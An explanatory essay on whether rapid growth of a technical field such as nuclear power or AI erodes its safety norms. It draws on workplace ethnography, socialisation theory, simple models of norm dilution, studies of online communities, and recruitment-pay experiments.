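# Does Rapid Growth of a Technical Field Erode Its Safety Norms?

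## What safety norms are and how newcomers learn them

People who work with dangerous technology rely on both written rules and unwritten safety norms. A safety norm is an informal expectation about caution that members of a field enforce on one another, for example that people should report their own errors. A field is all the people and organisations working on one technology. When a field grows very fast, as nuclear power once did and artificial intelligence is doing now, high pay can draw in thousands of people who have never handled the hazard before. Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether a field's caution survives that kind of growth and, if it does not, about who or what is to blame.

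A norm is easiest to see in cases the written rules don't clearly cover. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once considered a product that engineers at Company A had designed and approved, and that engineers at Company B had to produce. The design might have been unsafe. The society's code prohibited engineers from completing, signing or sealing plans for an unsafe design, but nobody had asked Company B's engineers to sign or seal anything, so on a literal reading the code allowed them to carry on. The board called that reading too narrow. An engineer at Company B who stops the job is doing what other engineers expect of a careful colleague, even though no sentence in the code plainly demands it.

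Stopping work can also be ordinary. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months that Havinga spent inside a water utility, partly riding along in repair trucks. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it back to the dispatchers with a note on what it needed. Crews did this because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast the shift. He saw only one stop that a checklist seemed to have prompted, on a site inside a rail corridor, though the operator phoned for a rail observer without opening the checklist. One worker dismissed "zero harm" as a motto, then added that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things."

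### Attitudes, practice and rules

Safety norms are part of safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when no rule settles the matter. People arguing about whether a culture has declined often go wrong because they confuse attitudes (what people believe about risk), practice (what they do) and formal rules (what managers and regulators have put in writing). Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

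The water utility's checklists show how written rules can become disconnected from practice. Before a hazardous job, crews had to mark off every hazard control on a tablet. All but one of the crews said that at least one item that day was impossible to do. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross. They also disagreed about what counted as "machinery". Havinga and colleagues found that the crews still did the work in much the same way, so rewording the list might not have changed what they did at the roadside.

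Attitudes can also change without making anyone safer. Airlines have long trained crew members to speak up to their superiors, and some of those courses made trainees more willing to challenge a superior during exercises. Havinga and colleagues reviewed that research and note that it has not shown that the wider training programmes improve safety.

Rules can also follow a norm only loosely. Many employers now have "stop-work authority" policies, which make every worker responsible for halting an unsafe job. SHRM, a US association for human resources staff, notes that the federal workplace safety regulator does not require them. SLAC, a US physics laboratory, has a written procedure that specifies whom a worker must notify after stopping. US law supports the norm only in part, since it protects workers who refuse their own dangerous work more than those who stop someone else's, according to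 the magazine Safety+Health. Employers often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which also gives the employer someone to hold accountable after an accident.

### Chernobyl and the measurement of culture

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body, introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the review meeting that followed that year's reactor accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The phrase spread quickly without an agreed meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group tried to settle on one, defining it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group wanted people to do more than follow good procedures "mechanically". They should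 also forgo shortcuts, seek help when they needed it, and practise "stopping and thinking if a problem arises". Managers should not tie rewards to output alone.

Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* summarises a later finding that the plant's operators put the reactor into a state that virtually guaranteed an accident, but broke no vital operating policies in doing so, because nobody had articulated any. Nor had anybody told the operating organisation what made the reactor so hazardous at low power. The accident does not necessarily mean that the operators lacked safety habits, since a habit of stopping when something looks dangerous is little use to people who cannot recognise the danger.

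The 1991 definition is one of several. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body, finds no universal definition and lists several alternatives, including "The way we do things around here". According to nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, the IAEA later added behaviours to the characteristics and attitudes in its own definition. This matters for measurement because a survey can collect attitudes, but someone has to observe behaviour.

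The advisory group treated culture as intangible and looked for the tangible traces it leaves. Three kinds of evidence are common, and each leaves something out.

Researchers can use questionnaires and interviews to ask staff about safety norms. The IAEA suggests finding out, for example, whether people follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, but it foresaw that everyone would reply "But this is what we do already". The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted on nuclearsafety.info, recommends looking for places where people's conduct differs from the values they profess. Self-reports can also understate safe behaviour. The water crews did not think of handing back a job as a safety decision, so a survey asking how often they stopped work for safety might have produced a low figure even though they stopped work often.

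Counts of incident reports are hard to interpret because they depend on both how many errors people make and what share of them they report. Suppose staff at a plant make 100 errors one year and report 20, then make 80 the next year and report half. Reports double to 40, even though errors fall by a fifth. The IAEA treats it as a good sign when staff start reporting errors that had no apparent consequences, and it warns managers against punishing people in ways that encourage concealment. A falling count may therefore mean that work has become safer or that staff have become more afraid to report errors. Serious accidents are harder to hide, but they are rare in most fields, and the IAEA expects a plant's safety record to reflect its culture only "in the long term".

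Audits examine training records, documents and working practices. When they rely on paperwork, they reproduce its errors and omissions. The utility required crews to inspect their vehicles before every shift, and one operator estimated that a thorough check of the truck, trailer and excavator could take two hours. Crews paid less attention to the slow or difficult items and lacked the skill to judge some of them, but none of this was visible on a completed form. The hazard checklists would mislead an auditor in the opposite way, by suggesting differences between crews who worked alike. Havinga discovered both problems by riding along with ten operators in one company's repair department, which would be impossible to do across a whole field.

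### How newcomers learn

Socialisation is the process by which newcomers learn and take on a group's norms. Later researchers have relied on the account in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977). It sorts the ways of bringing people into an organisation into pairs of opposite tactics, and predicts which tactics lead newcomers to change their roles and which do not. *Socialization practices and their consequences* (Epstein, 1983) uses seven pairs.

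| Pair of tactics | What differs for the newcomer | Tactic likelier to discourage innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal / informal | Separate training, or learning on the job | Formal |
| Collective / individual | Going through it in a group, or alone | Collective |
| Fixed / variable | A known timetable for moving up, or none | Variable |
| Tournament / contest | One failure closes off a career, or each round starts afresh | Tournament |
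| Sequential / random | Known steps towards a role, or no clear path | Sequential |
| Serial / disjunctive | Predecessors to learn from, or no role models | Serial |
| Investiture / divestiture | Keeping one's identity, or having to change it | Divestiture |

The theory concerns innovation in general, so it must be applied to safety with care. A newcomer who performs a role exactly as predecessors did will keep both their caution and their shortcuts. Schein's earlier work suggests how a newcomer could keep the caution without the shortcuts. He described a conformist who accepts all of an organisation's norms, a rebel who accepts none, and a "creative individualist" who accepts only the pivotal ones. An inventive engineer can therefore be a safe one, provided the organisation treats caution as pivotal and makes that clear to newcomers.

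Formal training is the most visible way newcomers learn safety norms. It takes them aside, gives them all the same experience and leaves little doubt about what they may do. According to the theory, however, people trained as a group may become loyal to each other and resist the organisation they are joining.

In an apprenticeship, newcomers learn one at a time from a senior colleague, so what they learn depends heavily on that colleague. At the water utility, new operators swapped rules of thumb about which jobs to hand back and discussed jobs they thought they should have stopped. Experienced operators told stories about finishing jobs they would normally have handed over. For operators who worked alone, the trade included knowing when to hand over a job.

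To study this in a fast-growing company, Epstein interviewed 13 supervisors in the main engineering group of a computer firm that had grown by more than 20% a year for six years. Twelve described an unstructured, sink-or-swim climate. Ten said that people learned the ropes "by osmosis", though newcomers often had a senior engineer assigned to guide them through the technical work. Six of the theory's seven predictions held. The other, that people without a clear schedule for promotion become anxious and conform, did not necessarily hold at this firm. The study did not cover safety, and it records what supervisors thought they were doing, which may differ from what newcomers experienced. It does show that a fast-growing engineering group can leave much of its teaching to chance and still regard this as a strength. The firm also hired people for being individualistic and creative, so some of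 the apparent success of its teaching may be due to hiring.

Newcomers learn many safety norms without being formally taught. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* (2018), a study of construction crews, applies social learning theory, the idea that people pick up behaviour by watching others and seeing what happens to them. Coworkers are persuasive models because they have the same status and face the same choices between safety and getting the job done. A newcomer who sees them skip a precaution without consequence can learn that it is optional, even if the induction course taught otherwise.

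That leaves sanction, meaning the rewards and punishments that follow when someone keeps or breaks a norm. Sanctions can teach newcomers a norm that the organization would not openly endorse. Talking About Organizations' *Socialization and Occupational Communities* describes Van Maanen's earlier research on police recruits, some of whom arrived highly motivated. Supervisors preferred less eager officers, because those who showed initiative made work for others and exposed them to risk, and the recruits soon learned to "lay low, don't make waves". The water operators, by contrast, knew of colleagues who had stopped work because of fatigue and had not been punished.

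### What would count as erosion

A safety norm has eroded when it existed, people followed it, and they now follow it less without a good reason. A field that never had the norm may be alarmingly careless, but growth cannot have eroded a norm that didn't exist. "Less" means on a smaller share of the occasions when the norm applies, because a field that doubles in size will contain more shortcuts even if nobody's conduct changes. A good reason is either evidence that the hazard is smaller than people feared or a new safeguard that does the same job. Biologists defend the later relaxation of genetic engineering rules by pointing to such evidence. Saving time is not a good enough reason, and neither is a short period without accidents if accidents were already rare.

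Suppose the water utility's crews began to hand back fewer jobs. If the company had just fitted every truck with better equipment, crews would have less reason to stop, and the change would be a justified relaxation. If it had instead cut the number of replacement crews, the hazards would be the same, but there would more often be no one to take over. Havinga and colleagues found that crews already continued urgent jobs in that situation. If they did so more often, the norm would have eroded, even if every operator still believed in stopping and none were new.

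There are four main views of how rapid growth affects a field's caution. One is that newcomers arrive faster than experienced members can teach them, so safety norms weaken on average even though nobody has abandoned them. Another is that high pay attracts people who cared less about safety before they joined. A third, more hopeful view is that growth replaces informal habits with written rules, training and inspection, which protect people better. The fourth is that competition and leaders' decisions erode caution, and that newcomers are no less careful than the colleagues they join.

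## The view that newcomers arrive faster than norms can be taught

Newcomers learn much of their caution from experienced colleagues, as the water utility's new operators did. This teaching takes veterans' time, and a field cannot quickly add veterans because experience takes years to gain. If the field doubles its intake, each veteran has twice as many newcomers to teach, and some newcomers end up learning from one another. The resulting fall in a norm's average strength is called dilution.

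Growth weakens enforcement as well as teaching. Veterans will probably correct a newcomer who skips a check in front of them, but other newcomers may say nothing because they don't know the check is required. They may then copy the shortcut, as the research on construction crews would suggest.

Someone who holds this view can expect caution to decline even if recruits are conscientious and leaders are sincere about safety. The view could also explain why veterans of a growing field complain about slipping standards while newer colleagues, who never saw the earlier standards, don't understand the complaint.

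### How short tenure becomes

The arithmetic is harsher than intuition suggests. Suppose a field grows at a steady rate g, and members leave at a steady rate x regardless of how long they have served. The intake of t years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gt), and only a fraction e^(−xt) of it is still there. Lengths of service therefore follow an exponential curve that falls at the rate g + x, and the median tenure is

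ln 2 / (g + x).

Both rates are continuous, so a field that doubles every year has a g of 0.69, not 1. If about 10% of its members also leave each year, the median time in the field is 0.693 / 0.793, or 0.87 years (about ten and a half months). With the same exits and no growth, the median would be almost seven years.

Teaching norms to newcomers depends on how many veterans there are for each of them. If a veteran is anyone with more than a year in the field, and 10% of members leave each year, a field that grows by 5% a year has about six veterans per newcomer. At 20% a year, roughly the pace of the computer firm where Epstein's supervisors said people learned "by osmosis", it has three. The field that doubles yearly has 0.8, and only one member in five has been there for more than two years. Leaving newcomers to absorb norms from the people around them may work well enough at 20% growth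 but fail at 100%, because most of those people are new too.

These figures apply differently to a field and to its employers. An engineer who changes companies is new to the company but not to the field, and brings whatever habits the two companies share. Short tenure at one employer can therefore make its staff seem less experienced than they are. Dilution is most severe when the whole field is growing, because companies can no longer solve the problem by hiring one another's veterans.

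### A simple model of commitment

Short tenure harms a norm only if people arrive without it and take time to learn it. A small model illustrates how these factors combine, but its numbers are invented and nobody has fitted it to a real field.

Let m be the share of members who keep a particular norm. Newcomers arrive at the entry rate E, which equals g + x, and a share c of them already keep the norm on arrival. Members who do not keep it take it up at a rate s, and members who do keep it let it lapse at a rate d. The share then changes at the rate

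E(c − m) + s(1 − m) − dm,

and it settles where these terms cancel out, at

m = (Ec + s) / (E + s + d).

Suppose that 30% of newcomers arrive with the norm (c = 0.3), that s is 1 a year and that d is 0.1. With no newcomers, 91% of members would keep the norm. At an entry rate of 0.2, 82% would. At 0.8, about the entry rate of the field that doubles yearly, the figure drops to 65%. Between those two entry rates, the share of members who ignore the norm nearly doubles, from 18% to 35%, even though c, s and d stay the same.

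This version understates how much growth erodes the norm, because it assumes that newcomers learn at the same speed whoever surrounds them. In the dilution argument, they learn from colleagues who keep the norm, so learning should slow as those colleagues become scarcer. Replacing s with s × m accounts for this and makes the fall steeper.

| Entry rate (E) | Newcomers who arrive with the norm (c) | Members who keep it, if learning speed is fixed | Members who keep it, if learning depends on colleagues |
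|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 82% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 65% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 82% | 80% |

The bottom row gives the main reason to doubt that growth must erode norms. If 70% of newcomers arrive with the norm, the fast-growing field does about as well as the slow one did. Careful hiring can therefore offset growth in theory. But the recruits must have learned the norm somewhere else, perhaps in an older field with similar hazards, and a field that doubles every year may run out of such people.

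Dilution should also be temporary. In the version with a fixed learning speed, if the entry rate falls back from 0.8 to 0.2, newcomers learn and become veterans fast enough to reverse half of the decline in a little over six months. If a norm stays weak for years after hiring slows, something other than dilution must be keeping it weak.

### What the simulations found

Organisation theorists have built more elaborate models of the same process. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2006) extended a computer simulation of hiring, socialisation and turnover that they first published in 1991. LaPlante (2006), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that they can vary how fast a firm grows, how selectively it hires, how much pressure to adapt comes from peers and how much from management, how many people leave, and "alienation", the degree to which people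 who fit in badly leave of their own accord. They compared several stylised types of organisation, including a Japanese-style firm and an entrepreneurial one, and examined growth and decline separately.

Some of the results support the dilution view. In one version of the model, organisations whose members differ more in length of service usually also have a more varied culture, though the strength of the link depends on the type of organisation. Overall, the results are less favourable to the view. *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) cites the book to support the claim that organisations keep their cultures to a remarkable degree through turnover, growth and decline.

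In a related simulation, *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison, 2002), every member of an organisation influenced every other, and the strength of each tie changed with how culturally similar the two people were. The initial ties were either random or based on the cohorts in which people had joined. With cohort-based ties, higher turnover strengthened the network of influence and spread influence more equally, which would not be expected if newcomers simply diluted the culture. Carroll and Harrison conclude that such ties make a culture more stable.

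How much this counts against dilution depends on what "stable" means. The network in their simulations settled into a steady pattern and fluctuated around it as people came and went. The small model above also settles, but it is just as stable at 65% as at 82%, so a field can keep a mediocre norm indefinitely. Strong ties within a cohort could also spread the wrong habits, for the same reason Van Maanen and Schein expected people trained as a group to resist the organisation they were joining.

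The more serious challenge to the dilution argument is that management can also socialise newcomers. LaPlante reports that in the version of the model for merging firms, the strongest effects came from selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation. Selective hiring and alienation affect who belongs to the organisation. Socialisation by management includes training classes, corporate retreats and bonuses, none of which requires a veteran to work alongside each newcomer. The dilution argument is strongest when veterans are the only teachers, but an organisation that knows it is about to grow can arrange for others.

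Alienation probably helps a fast-growing field less than it helps a merger. Suppose the people who leave are 30 percentage points less likely than average to keep the norm. In the illustration with an entry rate of 0.8, of which exits make up 0.1, this raises the share who keep the norm only from 65% to 67%. The effect is small because few people leave compared with the number who arrive.

All of these findings depend on the models' assumptions. For that reason, Carroll himself told LaPlante to treat the finding about alienation with caution, and Kitts and Trowbridge (2007), in *Shape up or ship out*, ran new experiments on a model of cultural transmission to test how robust its published conclusions were. The simulations show that growth can occur without diluting a culture, but they cannot show how often growth does dilute one.

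### When newcomers improve the norms

The argument so far rests on the assumption that what veterans know is worth passing on. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation whose beliefs may be wrong. In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the organisation's 50 members has a belief or no opinion about each fact, and so does its "code", the organisation's body of received wisdom. In every period, members adopt the code's beliefs with a fixed probability, which measures how fast the organisation socialises them. The code shifts towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than it is.

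March then had members leave at random and replaced them with people whose beliefs were random. Members' average knowledge fell as turnover rose, a dilution effect that he describes as strong. Turnover also made the code worse if members learned slowly, but a moderate amount improved it if they learned fast. Fast learners soon hold the same beliefs as the code, so they can no longer improve it, whereas a newcomer is occasionally right where the code is wrong. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, and the benefit came entirely from the differences in their beliefs. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organisations to March's simulation, also found low levels of turnover beneficial.

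Turnover helped most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no more accurate than guesswork, because everyone had come to agree and nobody could correct anyone else. When members had a 10% chance of leaving each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

In a young technology, veterans learned their safety habits on earlier versions. Some of those habits may guard against hazards that have shrunk but not against newer ones. Newcomers who ask why a precaution exists may therefore help the field.

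Two features of the model limit how far the point applies. March kept the organisation at 50 people, so each newcomer replaced someone and the organisation never grew. More importantly, the code always learns from members who are right about more facts than it is. In a hazardous field, people can rarely identify such members so reliably. Where serious accidents are rare, it may take years to find out whether a newcomer who calls a check pointless is perceptive or just inexperienced, and in the meantime the inexperienced newcomers are as likely to win the argument as the perceptive ones.

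March also found that recruits who already share the organisation's beliefs are much less useful as a source of new ideas, so the hiring policy that best protects a norm also makes it harder to correct. Employers can reduce this conflict by selecting for habits rather than opinions. They can look for people who report their own errors and stop when unsure, and still hire some who disagree with the veterans about where the danger lies. This is close to what Schein meant by accepting only an organisation's pivotal norms.

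### How quickly real employees adapt

The learning rate in the illustration was a guess. Srivastava and colleagues measured something similar at a mid-sized American technology firm, using 10.24 million internal emails that 601 full-time employees exchanged over five years. For each month, they compared the style of the emails a person sent with the style of those the same person received. They sorted words into categories such as pronouns, negations and emotions, so that people would not appear to fit in merely because they worked on the same product. Their measure of cultural fit is

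−log JS(O, I),

where O and I are the frequencies of the categories in outgoing and incoming mail. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The more a person writes like the people who write to them, the higher the score.

New employees began about 0.3 standard deviations below the firm's average. They adapted quickly at first, reached the average by the end of their first year and improved more slowly after that. In the field that doubles yearly, 55% of members have been there for less than a year, so if safety habits take as long to acquire as email style, more than half the field is still catching up at any time.

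The firm filtered people as well as teaching them. Employees at the fifth percentile of fit had a 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit. Newcomers who adapted quickly in their first six months were less likely to be dismissed, but no less likely to resign. The firm's head of personnel told Srivastava and colleagues that it put great emphasis on hiring people who would fit in. Newcomers still varied widely in fit when they arrived, which suggests that raising c from 0.3 to 0.7 would be hard in practice.

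The measure is a poor test of dilution because it compares people with their current correspondents, not with a fixed standard. If newcomers filled a department and the veterans began to write like them, everyone's fit would stay high while the culture changed completely. Writing style is also easy to copy. People may pick up the vocabulary of caution well before they are willing to lose time by handing back a job or delaying a launch.

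Leaders at Mortenson, an American construction company founded in 1954 that now has more than 7,000 employees, have been concerned that rapid growth might distance new staff from the founding family's vision. In January 2025 a researcher interviewed 28 employees, of whom 11 had been there for less than five years and 17 for more than fifteen. The two groups had no descriptions of the culture in common. Of the 17 veterans, 14 spoke of a family and seven said the culture was corporate or becoming so. Of the 11 newer employees, seven talked about diversity and inclusion and seven about teamwork.

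The newer employees were also much more likely than the veterans to say that people hired from outside construction needed more training (eight of 11, compared with three of 17). One interviewee described project managers in renewable energy who each oversee six projects and train four new hires on each, or 24 in total. Another said that engineers with no environmental background were handling environmental matters in the field and struggling to learn the compliance requirements.

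The dilution argument predicts a shortage like twenty-four learners per teacher, but that ratio doesn't show that any norm weakened. The interviews were about culture in general, and nobody had asked the veterans the same questions when they were new, so the difference in vocabulary may reflect generation more than the company's growth. The veterans had watched most of that growth and were the people best placed to notice obvious dilution at Mortenson, yet they were less likely than the newcomers to say that keeping the culture would take deliberate effort.

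### Online groups that took in a flood of newcomers

Online communities provide a more direct test, because they can multiply in size within months and leave a written record of how members behave. Their norms concern manners and quality, and breaking them rarely injures anyone, so these communities can show how norms pass to newcomers but not how people act when being careful means giving something up.

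The problem's popular name comes from Usenet, a network of text discussion groups older than the web. Every September, a new class of university students gained access, broke the groups' etiquette, and either learned it or lost interest within weeks. In late 1993, commercial services such as AOL began connecting their customers all year round. Regulars said that September had never ended, and "Eternal September" became the standard phrase for a community overwhelmed by newcomers. In the model's terms, the entry rate had previously fallen each autumn, giving regulars time to teach the newcomers, but now it stayed high. Most groups had no moderator, so newcomers learned the norms almost entirely from other users. This case fits the dilution argument better than any other, although much of the evidence comes from regulars' own complaints.

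Wikipedia's editors responded to a similar surge of newcomers by defending their standards with bots, software for quickly rejecting bad edits, and more written policy. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) found that these defences caused much of the decline in active editors that began in 2007. Well-meaning newcomers increasingly had their first contributions rejected, often by someone using a semi-automated tool, and those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. The written norms also became harder to change, particularly for newer editors.

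Wikipedia's veterans preserved its norms as newcomers arrived, but they drove away many of the people who would have become the next veterans. A hazardous workplace could make the same mistake by punishing errors so reliably that beginners leave or, as the IAEA feared, learn to conceal them. Wikipedia's rigid policies also resemble the code in March's organisation without turnover, where members no longer have anything to add to it.

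The strongest evidence against dilution comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate discussion communities. For years it subscribed every new account to a default set of communities, so any community added to the set received an enormous influx of newcomers that its members had not sought. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene and colleagues (2016) interviewed members of one such community, NoSleep, where people post horror stories and readers must treat every story as true. Newcomers could easily break that rule, but members reported that NoSleep handled the influx without serious trouble. The researchers credit software that limited violations, ordinary members who felt responsible for enforcing the rules, and an active, well-coordinated team of moderators.

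Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, found a pattern much like NoSleep's in ten communities that Reddit had added to its default set. They analysed more than 45 million comments from before and after the change. Users' approval ratings dipped just after the influx and soon returned to their old level or higher. Complaints about low quality became no more frequent, and the communities' language did not drift towards that of Reddit as a whole. Strong moderation helped. The simple model predicts this dip and recovery if newcomers learn fast.

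The evidence has weaknesses. Reddit presumably chose communities that were already in good order, and many new subscribers never post, so there were fewer new participants than new members. The approval ratings are also suspect, because newcomers vote and may have approved of one another's posts. The finding on language is harder to explain away, because a community that had absorbed the wider site's habits should have begun to use similar language.

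Usenet and Reddit seem to have differed mainly in who taught newcomers the norms. The norms suffered on Usenet, where newcomers could learn only from other users, who were increasingly new themselves, but held on Reddit, where moderators and software could reach every newcomer at once. A technical field can copy some of this with reviewers, mandatory checks and supervised first projects, but not all of it. A moderator can see and delete a bad post within minutes, whereas a skipped test in a laboratory or a piece of software may go unnoticed until something fails.

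### Where norms should be weakest

Unlike explanations based on pay, competition or leadership, dilution predicts that safety norms within a single field will weaken most where the share of recent arrivals is highest. A team of veterans should keep its habits even at a company that is rushing, and a team of mostly newcomers should be lax even where leaders care about safety. Norms should also recover within a year or two of a slowdown in hiring.

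A fair test of this view would compare teams that do similar work under similar pressure, with similar training, but differ in how many of their members are new. If newcomers dilute the norms, teams with more of them will skip more checks. Injury rates alone cannot confirm this, because new workers can get hurt through lack of skill while following every norm they know. Showing that fast-growing teams skip more checks is not enough either, because the teams that hire fastest often have the tightest deadlines.

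## The view that high pay attracts people who care less about safety

According to the dilution argument, newcomers could learn caution if somebody had time to teach them. Another view is that when a field begins to pay far more than the alternatives, it attracts people who come for the money and who may care less about safety from their first day. This is selection, a change in who joins or is hired rather than in people after they join.

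In the small model of commitment, high pay would lower c, the share of newcomers who arrive with the norm. People who came for the money may also learn the norm more slowly, which would lower s, the rate at which members take it up. With c at 30% and an entry rate of 0.8, halving s cuts the share of members who keep the norm from 65% to 53%. When the entry rate drops back to 0.2, the share recovers only to 70%, compared with 82% if s had not changed. Selection can therefore do damage that lasts after hiring slows, when dilution should fade.

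Pay could also weaken caution without changing who joins. It might change what people already in the field care about, an effect economists call motivation crowding. Large holdings of company shares might also give everyone, including veterans, a reason to carry on when they ought to stop. Better screening of applicants would not remove that incentive, because careful employees hold shares too.

### Who applies when the offer improves

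Economists have studied how a job's terms affect who applies by advertising the same job on different terms in different places. The jobs were in public service, and the experiments measured applicants' concern for their communities, which is at best a rough guide to how they would handle a hazard.

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, which advertised different salaries at randomly chosen sites. The following figures come from *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials. Sixty-five sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and 41 advertised 3,750. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam.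 Those from the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and 0.09 higher on an index of public service motivation, which included compassion and belief in social justice. They were also more conscientious on average. The higher salary seems to have attracted more talent without attracting less committed people, although it also gave applicants more reason to sound public-spirited.

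Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large NGO, was recruiting part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice and checks and to sell soap and medicines at a small profit. Earnings varied so much that BRAC could advertise very different figures for the same job. Each of 4,863 women saw one of three leaflets, which advertised monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), up to 30,000, or at least 7,000 (J-PAL, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*). The highest figure attracted three applicants per vacancy and the lowest attracted two. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised pay was high. Recruits who had seen the lowest figure carried out more pre- and postnatal checks than the others.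 After two years, those who had seen the highest figure were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on recruitment for a new civil service post in Zambia, the community health assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One advertised a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, and the other appealed to people who wanted to serve their community. Neither mentioned pay, so the experiment concerns career prospects, not salaries. Among the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview, those from the career districts had better exam results (24.8 points against 23.3). They also scored lower on prosociality, a measure of attachment to the community (2.34 against 2.51), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p =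 0.24).

The Zambian recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference between them would reflect who had applied. The recruits the career poster had attracted were as prosocial as the others and did the job better, making 29% more household visits. The share of underweight children under five was 25% lower in the areas they served.

### Why the experiments disagree

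Part of the answer is what people inferred about the job from the pay on offer. In Mexico, the higher salary was a third above the lower one, and applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job, so both salaries looked like ordinary pay for a government post. In Uganda, the highest figure on the leaflets was almost 29 times the lowest. Deserranno showed the same leaflets to another 6,845 women and asked half of them what they thought the work involved. J-PAL reports that 40.3% of the comparison group thought the job put making money ahead of improving health, and that the share was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the highest figure. Committed women may have stayed away because the leaflet seemed to describe a sales job.

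Another possible explanation for the high dropout in Uganda is that some women quit because their earnings disappointed them, whatever had drawn them to the job. Few promoters can have earned close to 200,000 shillings, and Ashraf and colleagues describe the women who left as negatively surprised by their earnings.

The employers also selected recruits differently. In Uganda a single BRAC officer picked one woman from two or three applicants, so a weaker pool led almost directly to weaker recruits. In Zambia a panel of five chose from nearly five interviewed candidates per post. The panels gave more weight to exam results than to commitment. In the career districts, ranking among the top three on exam results raised a candidate's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for ranking among the top three on prosociality. The panels still got committed recruits because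 the ablest applicants in both groups were also highly prosocial.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which people compare the job with what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays 60. Someone who could earn 70 elsewhere will take it only if the work itself is worth more than 10 to them, and someone who could earn 100 only if it is worth more than 40. The most able applicants give up the most income, so they must care the most about the work. If the pay rises to 80, someone who could earn 100 will take the job if the work is worth more than 20 to them, so commitment falls at that level of ability. But the job now also attracts people who could earn 120 and who value the work at more than 40. An employer who hires the most able applicants therefore gets more skilled staff who are no less committed.

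This reasoning depends on the job paying less than the ablest applicants could earn elsewhere. If it paid 150, none of them would need to value the work to take it. The Zambian result therefore offers little reassurance about a booming field that pays more than any other, because applicants no longer have to give up pay to join, which had screened out those who didn't value the work. Employers in such a field have to look for commitment in other ways, as Anthropic does by asking about money in interviews.

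### Whether pay changes the people already inside

Motivation crowding is the idea that a reward can weaken a person's own reasons for doing something. Suppose engineers report faults because they think a good engineer should, and their employer starts to pay a bounty for each report. Some may begin to see reporting as a service they sell, and skip faults that seem too minor to be worth the paperwork. Rewards for speed could weaken caution in the same way, by suggesting that the employer values speed more.

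One result in the Zambian study looks like crowding, though it may not be. Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that described the benefits of the job. After recruits from the community-service districts learned about their career prospects, they put 27% more weight on careers and 15% less on serving the community. But because the number of beans was fixed, recruits who gave more to one card had to give less to another. They may have cared about their communities as much as before and learned that the job had another attraction. Only 4% of them dropped out during the year's training.

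Experiments on incentives have mostly found that they help. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, reports that financial incentives and community monitoring both made a difference in Sierra Leone, "with limited crowding out". *Financial Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, by Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2021), found that incentives in a Sierra Leonean public health organisation produced the most output when frontline workers shared them equally with their supervisors. *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* (2023) describes a trial across 214 Ugandan villages in which health promoters earned a margin on the goods they sold and small payments for timely services. The programme had substantially improved health after three years, but the trial tested the programme as a whole and does not show whether unpaid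 promoters would have done better.

These results are weaker evidence about caution than about effort. An incentive for household visits should produce more visits, even if it crowds out things that nobody pays for or counts. In a hazardous job, those things include double-checking a result and admitting a mistake. The IAEA's advisers warned managers against tying rewards to output alone for this reason. The claim that high pay makes existing staff careless is therefore unproven, but the Sierra Leone studies do not rule it out.

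### Shares that nobody wants to lose

Fast-growing technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments, commonly over four years. Those who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit any unvested shares. This ties employees' wealth to staying at the company and to its continued growth.

Suppose an engineer received $4 million in shares a year ago. She now owns $1 million and has $3 million still to vest. She thinks a launch should wait. If she objects, there is a 5% chance that she will lose her job and a 20% chance that she will delay the launch, which would cut the share price by 10%. Objecting costs her, on average, about

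0.05 × $3m + 0.20 × 0.10 × $4m = $230,000.

If the share price triples during a boom, the cost rises to $690,000, although the hazard is the same and so is she.

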